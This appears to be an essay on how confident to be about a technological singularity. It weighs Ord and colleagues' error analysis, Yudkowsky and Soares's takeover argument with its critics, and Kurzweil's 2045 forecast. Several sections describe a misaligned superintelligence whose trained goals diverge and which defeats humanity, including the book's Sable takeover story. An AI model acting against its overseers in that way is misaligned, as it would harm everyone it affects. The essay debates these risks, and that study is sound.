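| 99% | 99.2% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 1 in 20,000 |

The fallback figures of 30 and 5 per cent matter because an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. Each person has to estimate them from evidence that doesn't depend on the argument, such as reference classes or a panel of experts.

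To estimate the chance that an argument is sound, Ord and colleagues suggest looking separately at its theory, its model and its calculations. In the case for a software explosion, the theory might be that research effort drives progress in a regular way. The model is then the equation containing *r*, and the calculation is the working that produces a date. If a reader gives the theory 95 per cent, the model 85 per cent supposing that the theory holds, and the calculation 99 per cent, the whole argument gets

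0.95 × 0.85 × 0.99 = 0.80

Competent people have made mistakes in theories, models and calculations. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay produces heat. In 1954, American physicists expected 4 to 8 megatons from a bomb test called Castle Bravo and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Hospital staff get about 1 or 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though a patient's life may depend on them.

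Ord and colleagues also cite an estimate that if all journals checked biomedical papers as closely as the top journals do, they would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 of them. This is only a rough guide to other fields. But singularity arguments have been checked much less than most medical papers, so it would be odd to assume they contain fewer errors.

### The Large Hadron Collider

Before the Large Hadron Collider started up, some people feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with a series of arguments, each of which would help if the one before it failed. Tiny black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, cosmic rays would have made them too, and the Earth's survival would show that they were harmless unless they quickly lost their electric charge, which known physics makes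 unlikely. If they did lose it, holes that could eat the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Giddings and Mangano gave no probability in their paper, but Mangano spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). That figure can describe the risk only if the physics is right. Suppose the argument has a one in a billion chance of containing a serious error, and that disaster would then have a one in a billion chance of happening. The total risk is then 10⁻¹⁸, which is 10²² times as large.

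An earlier safety argument had contained a flaw. Physicists had put the risk that an American collider would turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter at under two in a billion per year, because planets and stars had survived collisions with cosmic rays. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that all observers find their own planet intact, however dangerous such collisions are. Their corrected estimate was even lower, under one in a trillion per year, so the flaw did no harm, but nobody could have known it was harmless before finding it.

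Ord and colleagues then asked what it would take to call the new collider safe. Suppose people would accept 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of destroying the Earth must be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the chance of a serious flaw in the safety argument is one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given such a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody should assume a figure that low without arguing for it, and recommended more work before anyone relied on the safety report alone.

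This is the weakest part of their case. If the physicists' argument failed, that would remove a reason to expect safety without giving a reason to expect disaster, and many physicists would put the remaining risk far below 0.15 per cent. But that lower figure is a judgement that needs defending, and the published calculation doesn't include it. The collider's safe operation since then doesn't settle the matter, because it would almost certainly have run safely even if the risk of disaster were one in a million.

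The same doubts apply to *Probing the Improbable*, as Ord and colleagues admit. In their main example, they revise a report's probability of a catastrophe from one in a billion to one in a million. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that this revision is wrong, the probability is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

### The cost of saying 100 per cent

In 1650 Oliver Cromwell urged the leaders of the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". The statistician Dennis Lindley named a rule after Cromwell that reserves probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that logic alone makes false or true. As Good recognised, no evidence can move someone from either extreme. Lindley's example was someone who gives zero probability to the Moon being made of green cheese. That person would have to go on disbelieving it even if astronauts came back with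 samples of the cheese.

Probabilities very close to 0 or 1 are nearly as hard to change as 0 and 1 themselves. Suppose some new result in AI research is a thousand times as likely if a singularity is coming as if one isn't. A sceptic who had put the chance of a singularity at 1 per cent would raise it to 91 per cent, but one who had put it at one in a million would raise it to only 0.1 per cent.

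Extreme probabilities also do badly under the logarithmic rule, which gives a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The table shows a forecaster's average penalty if she gives the same probability to many events, of which 90 per cent happen.

| Probability stated | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 |
| 80% | 0.362 |
| 90% | 0.325 |
| 99% | 0.470 |
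| 99.9% | 0.692 |
| 99.99% | 0.921 |
| 100% | infinite |

Under the logarithmic scoring rule, someone who says 99.9 per cent about events that happen 90 per cent of the time scores about as badly as someone who knows nothing and says 50 per cent. Raising a forecast from 90 to 99.9 per cent reduces the penalty by 0.104 points when the event happens, but adds 4.6 points when it doesn't. The higher forecast therefore improves the average score only if the events happen at least 97.8 per cent of the time.

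The Future of Life Institute's *Predicting the Future of Life* (2016) distinguishes calibration from resolution, which is how close forecasts are to 0 or 100 per cent. Many people predicted that they would win a $1.5 billion Powerball draw in the United States, and their forecasts had excellent resolution but terrible calibration. Bold forecasts are more useful than timid ones when they are right, so the logarithmic rule rewards resolution, but only in people calibrated well enough to justify it.

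### How astronomers earn it

On 12 August 2026 a total solar eclipse crossed Greenland, Iceland and Spain, as astronomers had predicted decades earlier. In a case like this, every part of Ord and colleagues' formula favours confidence. Centuries of successful predictions support the laws of motion, so the argument is very probably sound. And the eclipse would be almost certain even if the theory were wrong. Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity and the dates of eclipses hardly changed. Babylonian astronomers, who had no theory of gravity, knew that similar eclipses return after about 18 years and 11 days. If the theory has a 99.99 per cent chance of being adequate, and the eclipse a 99 per cent chance of arriving even if it isn't, the chance of a miss is

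0.0001 × 0.01 = one in a million

Lottery organisers can be just as confident that a particular ticket will lose. They know how many combinations there are, and if they were badly wrong, they would soon pay out too many jackpots.

A record of successful predictions can support high confidence even without a theory, but only if it is long. Under Laplace's rule, a method needs 998 correct predictions without a failure before we can give its next prediction a 99.9 per cent chance of being right. Nobody can have such a record for singularities. Confidence about an unprecedented event is still possible. Fermi's chain reaction was the first of its kind, but he had measured the quantity that decided the outcome, whereas researchers have only rough estimates of *r*.

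Alexander argues on Slate Star Codex that people who say a technology won't arrive have often been wrong too, even when they knew the field better than anyone. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, and two years later the two of them flew. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "the merest moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce it. These cases are hand-picked, and people have also wrongly predicted that plenty of inventions would arrive. But the cases show that expert knowledge of today's obstacles doesn't justify odds of a million to one against anyone overcoming them.

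### Predicting the end without the route

Astronomers can calculate the Moon's path all the way to an eclipse. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book about superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can sometimes be very confident about where a process will end without knowing how it will get there. They use "superintelligence" to mean a machine that exceeds every human at almost every mental task.

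Yudkowsky and Soares are sure of a conditional claim. As *Book Review* quotes it, if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques and current understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Adler, in *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists some things they don't claim to know, including when someone will build it, whether today's kind of AI can lead to it, and how it would defeat people. They expect somebody to build it eventually, because physics allows it and companies are trying. But they also think people could learn to control such a machine given enough time, and they want a treaty to provide that time.

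Their near-certainty concerns only the last step in Nielsen's chain, from superintelligence to a transformed world. A person could agree with them completely and still think a singularity is unlikely this century because she expects the treaty to succeed.

Their examples include an ice cube in a cup of water, which will melt though nobody can say where each molecule will go, and the chess program Stockfish, which will beat you though you can't predict its moves. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an older essay, Yudkowsky makes the same point with Garry Kasparov and with a friend driving him to the airport in a strange city. Yudkowsky can't guess any of the turns but knows where the car will end up. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, he describes a man who put his chance of winning the lottery at fifty-fifty, since either he would win or he wouldn't. A confident forecast that the man will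 lose needs hardly any evidence, though it may sound bold to him.

These predictions are all justified, but partly by knowledge we don't have about a superintelligence. People have watched ice melt and lost to Stockfish countless times. We also know that Stockfish is trying to win and that the friend is driving to the airport, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody can tell in advance what a superintelligence would want. The lottery is the closest comparison, because they think hardly any of the goals a machine might acquire in training are best served by keeping people alive and well. But with a lottery, we know the number of tickets and that the draw is fair. A machine's goals aren't drawn at random, because developers train it on human writing, test it and train it again. The disagreement is about how much this improves the odds.

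Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it doesn't improve them nearly enough. Developers grow AI systems by adjusting billions of numbers, and can't tell from those numbers what a system will do in new conditions. Evolution favoured ancestors who liked nourishing food, but nobody could have predicted from this that their descendants would love ice cream, which didn't exist yet. A machine's goals could differ from its training in equally odd ways, and a superintelligence would be powerful enough to act on those goals against our wishes. Developers can test their methods only on machines too weak to kill everyone, and the methods then have to work the first time on one that could.

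### Objections and replies

In *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Collier says that their certainty depends on a fast takeoff, a sudden jump from below human level to far above it. She finds only two sentences about fast takeoff in the book's introduction and no defence of the idea. If machines improve gradually, people will have many chances to learn from mistakes that don't kill everyone. She also notes that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent years there.

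Yudkowsky replied that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. He has a point, because however slowly machines improve, one will eventually be the first that could win a fight with humanity. But if progress is gradual, that machine will be only slightly stronger than one people have already tested, so more of what they have learned should still apply. The danger therefore remains in a slow takeoff, but there is much less reason to be certain about it.

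In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) finds that Yudkowsky and Soares haven't settled how hard it is to align a machine, whether a misaligned one would win, or what people will do before anyone builds it. Engineers can pause AI training and run tests, which no one could do with evolution. Weaker AI systems might also help align or monitor stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust. That is possible, but Kraus thinks it is hard to rule out systems that are both useful and safe enough.

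Kraus also criticises the book's story about a machine called Sable that takes over the world. When the story begins, Sable is good enough at mathematics to solve the Riemann hypothesis, yet its makers do no real safety testing and governments have no meaningful AI rules. Kraus finds this implausible, because job losses, deepfake scams and other visible disruptions could alarm people and lead to new rules before then. His criticism doesn't refute the book, since Yudkowsky and Soares write on its website, in *Resources for Part II*, that the story "isn't a prediction". They doubt that alarm would help much, because they think humanity responds badly to shocks. Kraus answers that assessing so sweeping a claim would take another book.

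The philosopher William MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover at roughly 1 to 10 per cent. In the discussion of *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he asks how anyone can be so confident that all the safety work people might do, including with AI's help, will be insufficient. A commenter asked in return why anyone should be so confident that it will be sufficient. That is a good question for someone who is sure of a safe outcome, but MacAskill isn't. Putting the risk at 10 per cent doesn't require ruling out nearly every way of being wrong, as putting it at 99 per cent does.

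Max Harms, who works at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, thinks critics who call the book overconfident have misread it. In his view, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone will die, but not that readers should give this a probability above 90 per cent. The probability that everyone will die if the argument is sound, P(X | A), differs from the overall probability that everyone will die, P(X). An author can reasonably present an argument and leave readers to judge how likely it is to be sound. But then readers can't tell from the title's flat wording how sure they should be.

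Kraus reports that Yudkowsky told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI. Even if death were certain when the book's argument is sound, and 30 per cent likely when it is not, Yudkowsky would have to be 99.3 per cent sure that the argument is sound. He would also have to be at least 99.5 per cent sure that someone will build the machine in Roose's lifetime, which the book treats as hard to predict.

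### Acting without being sure

Two contributors to the symposium on Chalmers's paper thought people should worry about other things, such as the environment or dependence on the internet. Chalmers answered that if there is even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it. That would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment.

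In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander argues that not knowing what will happen is no reason to stop worrying. He calls the contrary view the safe uncertainty fallacy and accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of it. Cowen had written that nobody foresaw what fire or the printing press would do, that nobody can foresee what AI will do, and that "we should take the plunge". Alexander replies that if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth, we would have no idea what was going to happen, and our ignorance would hardly be a reason to relax.

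Cowen's better point in the same passage is that it is easier to tell a story in which everything is destroyed than one in which millions of people adapt in ways nobody has thought of yet, so people who discuss the future for long enough may talk themselves into pessimism. This is a reason to lower an estimate that came mainly from telling stories. It doesn't show how far to lower it, and Cowen gives no number, only the phrase "distant possibility".

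Alexander himself goes too far when he says that if we are totally uncertain about a statement, we should give it a probability of 50 per cent. By that rule, if we knew nothing about the colour of a ball, we would have to give 50 per cent each to red, blue and green, which adds up to more than 100 per cent. Ignorance is no more a reason to believe a claim than to deny it, and both sides need evidence for their figures.

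### Small probabilities need evidence too

In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, from December 2025, Thorstad objects to what he calls the nontrivial probability gambit. Someone makes a startling claim about the far future, and critics reply that it is implausible and that nobody has given good evidence for it. The defender offers no evidence but says that the claim must have at least a 1 per cent chance of being true, and that 1 per cent is enough when so much is at stake.

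Anyone can say that any claim has a 1 per cent chance of being true. Thorstad imagines a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas songs for ever. The stakes would be enormous, but he would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. At most a hundred mutually incompatible claims can each have a 1 per cent chance, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 100 per cent. And an argument that needs three independent 1 per cent chances to come true has only a one in a million chance of succeeding.

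The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad had criticized, replied that he had only been explaining how expected value works. He objected that Thorstad had set a hypothesis aside just by calling it "inconclusive", which isn't a good enough reason when the stakes are high enough. He added that the time of carols is far less credible than the hypothesis they were discussing, that the risk of human extinction is high now but will later fall and stay low.

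Both of them are right on their main point. A high-stakes claim can't be dismissed just because it is unproven, but putting a number on it doesn't make it worth acting on either. How far Thorstad's objection applies to a singularity depends on how detailed the claim is. The time of carols is one very specific story, while "a singularity by 2040" covers a great many. The broader claim is also supported by evidence, including the measured speed of AI progress and the opinions of professional forecasters. A figure of a few per cent for that claim is therefore not made up, though it would be for the claim that the singularity will fill the galaxy with happy minds.

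*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar reply to the worry that a large enough imagined disaster would justify banning almost anything. It argues that the worry doesn't apply to an AI disaster, because the probabilities people give to one are far from tiny. For tiny probabilities, Ord and colleagues give the example of dropping a pencil, which might conceivably destroy the world. With no known mechanism, not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out.

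How probable the event has to be before we act depends on what the action costs. If a measure would prevent some share of a loss, it is worth taking on expected value when

probability > cost / (loss × share prevented)

Suppose a bad singularity would do $100 trillion of damage, a figure that is far too low if everyone dies. A research programme that costs $1 billion and would prevent 1 per cent of the damage is worth funding if the probability of a bad singularity is above 0.1 per cent. A worldwide halt that costs $20 trillion and would prevent 90 per cent of the damage is worth it if the probability is above about 22 per cent. Someone who puts the probability at 5 per cent should therefore support the research but not the halt. Thorstad's demand for evidence matters a lot to someone deciding between 1 per cent and 0.001 per cent. But someone who is 90 per cent sure should already support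 both measures, and becoming 99.9 per cent sure would not change either decision.

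## A worked assessment of Kurzweil's singularity by 2045

Ray Kurzweil has made dated forecasts for more than 25 years, and he and others have scored many of them. This makes his claim that a singularity will arrive by 2045 easier to test than most. The claim contains several predictions, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### What he expects and how sure he is

In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Judges in this test exchange text messages with a program and with people, and the program passes if they can't tell which is which. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he keeps that date and expects the Singularity around 2045. He means that people will connect the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, to computers in the cloud and become millions of times more intelligent. This is narrower than what Good meant, because it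 excludes machines that far surpass us but stay separate from us.

Kurzweil's predictions vary between sources. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as expecting a billionfold gain by 2045, a thousand times the gain in his book. His standard for 2029 also varies. In an interview reported in TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, he required a machine that can do what an expert in every field can do, but he has also said that it will do everything any human being can, which would include manual work such as mending a pipe.

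Kurzweil gives no probabilities. He earlier spoke of destiny, but in his 2024 book he writes that "our very survival is in question" if people fail to meet the scientific, ethical, social and political challenges. He is firmer about 2029. In an interview summarised in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he kept both dates and said that people would not yet be convinced in 2026.

Many of Kurzweil's readers say that people will inevitably merge with far more intelligent machines by the end of 2045. This section tests their claim, since Kurzweil himself does not now say that the merger is inevitable.

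### The argument as premises

1. The computing power a dollar buys will keep growing exponentially until 2045, because a new technology will replace each one that reaches its limits.
2. With that much computing power and suitable software, machines will match the best human experts.
3. The machines will then go far beyond them.
4. Engineers will learn to connect the machines to the neocortex.
5. Enough people will use these connections to transform humanity.

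Kurzweil calls the general pattern behind the first premise the "law of accelerating returns". In his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, he accepted that each technology follows an S-curve. But he argued, as Fisher and Severini explain, that successive technologies form a "cascade of S-curves" whose combined growth is exponential. His main chart, which plots computing power per dollar, is directly relevant only to the first premise.

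### Computing power per dollar

Kurzweil's figures imply the following doubling times. The gain since 1939 comes from a talk quoted in *Ray Kurzweil*, a page of updates on his work. The forecast comes from the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009).

| Period | Gain per dollar | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1939–2024 | 75 quadrillion-fold | 18 months |
| 1959–2023 | 1.6 trillion-fold | 19 months |
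| 2005–2023 | 11,200-fold | 16 months |
| Forecast in 2009 for the next 25 years | Billionfold | 10 months |

The trend is impressive because it has lasted 85 years, through several changes of technology. By Farmer and Lafond's simple formula, if one-year forecasts are typically wrong by a factor of 1.2, a forecast for 2045 based on 85 years of data would typically be wrong by a factor of only about 2.4. The trend data are Kurzweil's, though, and modern AI chips gain some of their speed by using less precise numbers, so a "calculation" is not always the same amount of work.

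The growth has been slower than the billion-fold gain in 25 years that Kurzweil predicted. Doubling every 16 months gives about a 440,000-fold gain over that period. *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) described the growth as doubly exponential, meaning that the doubling time shrinks. His 2024 book describes a roughly straight line on a logarithmic chart, which is ordinary exponential growth.

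In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil chose 2045 because he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by then. He put the total capacity of all human brains at 10²⁶ calculations per second, so a trillion dollars' worth of such computers would have a billion times that capacity. A leading Nvidia chip of 2024 does about half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, or 5 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. Reaching 10²⁶ would take 37.5 doublings, or 50 years at 16 months each, so the computers he expected by 2045 would arrive in about 2074.

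Kurzweil can answer that software is improving too. If the computing power that algorithms need keeps halving every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated for language models up to 2023, the combined performance of hardware and software doubles every 5.3 months. The equivalent of 10²⁶ then arrives in 2041. But software would have to become more than 30 million times as efficient, and nobody knows whether that is possible. The hardware chart therefore no longer supports 2045 without the software trend, which has a much shorter history.

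### Modis and the ceiling

Modis, whose dispute with Kurzweil is now twenty years old, argues that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, uses the logistic curve, in which growth is proportional both to what has already grown and to what remains:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

Here *M* is the ceiling, *t₀* the midpoint and α the steepness. Modis argues that the cascade of S-curves itself follows a larger S-curve, so it also flattens. He also objects that Kurzweil judges his exponential fits by their correlation with the data, which can be high even when another curve fits better. Using a stricter measure, he found that a logistic curve fitted American economic output about three times as well as an exponential.

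These are sound criticisms, but Modis then tries to estimate how high the ceiling is. He reasons that a trend has little effect on society until it reaches roughly a tenth of its ceiling, so any trend that already matters can grow only about tenfold more. In his examples the limit was at most fourteenfold. His rule has failed for computing power per dollar, the trend that matters most here, which grew about 300-fold between 2012 and 2023 according to Kurzweil's figures.

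Modis's forecasts for the internet also failed. In *The end of the internet rush*, Modis (2005) announced that the boom years were over. In 2012 he repeated that use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72 per cent of the population, that the European Union would not rise much above 67 per cent, and that the rest of the world would level off at 33 per cent. But Asymco's *On the future of the internet and everything* (2014) puts American use in 2012 at 81 per cent. Modis's three ceilings imply that about 37 per cent of the world's people would be online. The actual share was 35 per cent at the end of 2012 and, according to Transforma Insights, 66.5 per cent at the end of 2023.

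Modis was right that internet adoption would follow an S-curve. APNIC's *Life on the Internet adoption curve* (2026) describes this pattern and reports that adoption has probably begun to flatten for much of the internet. But he was wrong to think that early data could show where the curve would flatten. His population forecasts have the same weakness. He put the ceiling at 9 billion people when he fitted data from the twentieth century, and at 1,750 billion when he fitted data from the last two thousand years. Kurzweil's exponential will therefore end, but Modis gives no good reason to think it will end before 2045.

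### Who chose the milestones

Kurzweil's longest chart runs from the Big Bang to the internet. It plots the time between major events, which shrinks steadily towards the present. He cites 15 lists of milestones as evidence that evolution and technology have been speeding up all along.

Modis, who collected the data for this chart, says in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that he had 14 lists, not all of them independent. One consisted of his own guesses, and another came without dates, which he added himself. The other lists influenced him in both cases. One list was an assignment that a biology professor had posted for a class. Only Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar" covered the whole period with its own dates. According to Modis, Kurzweil added a fifteenth list that was just the average of 13 others.

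The pattern could also arise because people know far more about recent events than about ancient ones. Suppose important events happen at a constant rate, but the chance of one getting onto a list is inversely proportional to its age. The lists would then contain as many events from 10 to 100 years ago as from 1 billion to 10 billion years ago. They would show steady acceleration on Kurzweil's scales even though there was none, and a historian in 1500 could have drawn much the same line ending in 1500. Modis raises this possibility himself, and says someone told him that Facebook belonged on the list.

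Extending the milestones also gives a bad forecast. In Modis's exponential fit, new milestones on the scale of the internet or nuclear energy were due in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. By 2022 they would come every six days, and within another year change would become infinite. Modis warned that the date could easily be off by more than twenty years, so the chart adds almost nothing to the case for 2045, though Kurzweil doesn't rely on it for that date.

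### A mechanism for chips, but not for bodies

Kurzweil offers a cause for his law. Engineers use the latest computers to design the next ones, and when a technology stops improving, the pressure to replace it increases. In the 1950s engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, so they turned to transistors and then to integrated circuits.

This is a reasonable account of what happened, but pressure to find a replacement doesn't guarantee that one exists or will be ready in time. The account also lacks a quantity like *r*, the returns to research, that would explain why computing power per dollar doubles every 16 months rather than every 10 or 30. The law mostly describes the data and only partly explains it.

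Kurzweil's claim of exponential growth is even vaguer when he applies it to progress in general. The online supplement *Appendix L* criticises his statement that the achievements of the twentieth century would be repeated in 14 years and then again in 7. If the intervals kept halving from 2000, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. That would be hyperbolic rather than exponential growth, and Kurzweil says he does not expect progress to become infinite.

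Kurzweil limits the law to information technologies. He excludes razors because they are "not (yet) an information technology". The "yet" is a warning sign, since a defender could say the same of anything that fails to improve. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* suggests that he chose only technologies that fit the law, but this complaint means little without an example.

By 2010 Kurzweil thought medicine had become an information technology. The cost of reading a person's genome fell by about 99.997 per cent after 2005. But in 2001 he had predicted that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to life expectancy every year. *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'* (Hopewell, 2026) reports that in June 2026 this turning point was still about a decade away. Reading genes became cheap, but treatments still have to work in human bodies, and testing them takes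 years. Premise 4, the connection to the neocortex, faces the same obstacle.

### His forecasting record

In 2010 Kurzweil scored the 147 predictions he had made in the 1990s for 2009. He counted 115 as correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. The first two categories together give the 86 per cent accuracy rate that people have quoted ever since.

In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong had two groups of volunteers score 172 predictions from the same book. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports a similar later exercise. Luu's *Futurist predictions* used a list from Wikipedia.

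| Scored by | Predictions for | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Armstrong's other group | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Later volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | Various years | 7% | Not given |

Much of the gap comes from how generously Kurzweil interprets his own predictions. He counted phones in pockets and music players clipped to sleeves as fulfilling his prediction that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. For his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be in common use, he counted some memory chips and camera sensors. He also allows himself a few extra years, because he made his predictions by decade.

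The scorers also divided the text differently. Armstrong's list treats "intelligent roads are in use" and "local roads are still mostly conventional" as two predictions, so Kurzweil gets one right by saying that most roads won't change. Some volunteers may also have been unaware that certain products existed. None of this comes close to explaining a fall from 86 per cent to 42 per cent.

Armstrong calls Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. That seems fair, since many of the predictions were specific and a guesser would probably have got fewer than 30 per cent right, although nobody has measured what a guesser would score. Kurzweil was less accurate at twenty years than at ten, and he made the 2045 forecast forty years ahead, in 2005. A commenter on Armstrong's post noticed that Kurzweil overestimates changes in hardware and biology but does much better on software.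 This makes his 2029 forecast, which is mainly about software, more credible than his 2045 forecast, which also depends on a revolution in brain implants.

### The 2029 forecast in late 2026

Kurzweil deserves a lot of credit for predicting human-level AI by 2029. TWiT reports that experts at a Stanford conference in 2000 thought that was about a century away. By May 2022, the consensus on the forecasting website Metaculus matched his date. Since then, the longer time horizons measured by METR and the AI Futures Project's return to a 2027 forecast have also supported it.

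Other evidence is less favourable. OpenAI's agents still fail at many research tasks that take people a few hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought a similar milestone unlikely even by 2039, although they answered before the latest acceleration.

The answer also depends on which of his standards we use. These are illustrative probabilities for the end of 2029:

| Standard | Probability |
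|---|---|
| Passes a long, strict Turing test | 70–95% |
| Matches top experts in every non-physical field | 30–70% |
| Does everything any person can do, including physical work | 5–25% |

Kurzweil has a bet on the Turing test with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules stricter than most. Kurzweil points out that a machine could fail by being too good, because solving any mathematical problem instantly would give it away. Someone would have to train the machine to hide such abilities, and companies have little reason to do so. Kurzweil could therefore lose the bet even if he is right about what machines can do.

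### From superhuman machines to merger

The next table divides the 2045 claim into four steps and gives each an illustrative probability, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

| Step, by the end of 2045 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches top experts in every non-physical field | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| AI goes far beyond them | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Brain connections make healthy people vastly more intelligent | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
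| Enough people use them to transform humanity | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| **All four multiplied** | 0.1% | 3.3% | 24% |

For the middle column, the arithmetic is

0.85 × 0.65 × 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.033

The first two steps alone have a combined probability of 55 per cent. So a reader can think it more likely than not that machines will far surpass people by 2045, and still think Kurzweil's Singularity very unlikely by then.

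The connection to the brain gets the lowest figures because there is so little evidence for it. Kurzweil expects tiny robots to enter the brain through its capillaries. Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității* (October 2026) points out that nobody has demonstrated the abilities he predicts. The high figure is 0.40 rather than 0.05 because superhuman AI might speed up the research enormously. But surgeons would still have to test the devices on living people, and the results would have to be good enough for healthy people to want the devices.

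Some people may refuse on principle to merge with machines. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you". If she is right, people who try to merge may die in the process, and different people will take their place.

To find the most important input, we can change one figure at a time and leave the others at their middle values.

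| Figure changed | Total at its low value | Total at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches experts | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| AI goes far beyond them | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Brain connections work | 0.7% | 8.8% |
| Enough people use them | 1.7% | 5.8% |

Better evidence about brain connections would therefore change the answer most. Most of the public argument about Kurzweil is about when AI will reach the human level, but better evidence about that would change the answer least.

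People might also merge with machines without implants, for example by copying their minds into computers. A reader who gives such routes another 3 per cent would raise the total to about 6 per cent.

The definition of a singularity makes a bigger difference. If it only requires machine intelligence to transform human affairs, the last two steps are unnecessary. We can replace them with a single step, that far superior machines transform the world by 2045, and give it low, middle and high probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The overall probabilities become 6, 33 and 79 per cent, so the middle estimate is ten times as high as for the merger.

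Kurzweil sometimes defines the merger with machines more loosely. He told Fortune that people have already put language and purpose into machines, and that this is "a way of us expanding who we are". If using a chatbot counts as merging, the merger has already happened, and predicting it didn't require a law of the universe. Fortune notes that he advises Subsense, a company that develops brain–computer interfaces, which gives him a financial reason to expect them to succeed.

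None of these totals is near the 99 per cent or more that a claim of inevitability needs, and 85 years of data on the price of computing can't show that brain connections will work by 2045.

### What should change the estimate before 2045

The observations below would all come well before the deadline. The table starts from the middle estimate of 3.3 per cent and uses illustrative guesses about how likely each observation is if the merger will happen by 2045 and if it won't.

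| Observation | Likely if merger is coming | Likely if not | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches top experts in every non-physical field by the end of 2029 | 80% | 50% | 5.2% | 1.4% |
| Computing power per dollar grows at least 38-fold from 2023 to 2030 | 70% | 50% | 4.6% | 2.0% |
| By 2035, implants make healthy volunteers think clearly better than they do with AI on a screen | 60% | 5% | 29% | 1.4% |

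Doubling every 16 months would produce the 38-fold gain in seven years. If the gain is less than tenfold, the doubling time will have risen above two years, and software will have to supply even more of the growth.

The comparison with AI on a screen matters because an implant that only lets someone type a question by thinking would be no better than a fast keyboard. Kurzweil expects connections between the neocortex and the cloud in the 2030s, so trials in healthy people should begin by about 2035 if he is on schedule. If his 2029 forecast comes true, it should raise a reader's estimate of the merger in this example only from 3.3 to 5.2 per cent, although many people will say that he was right all along.
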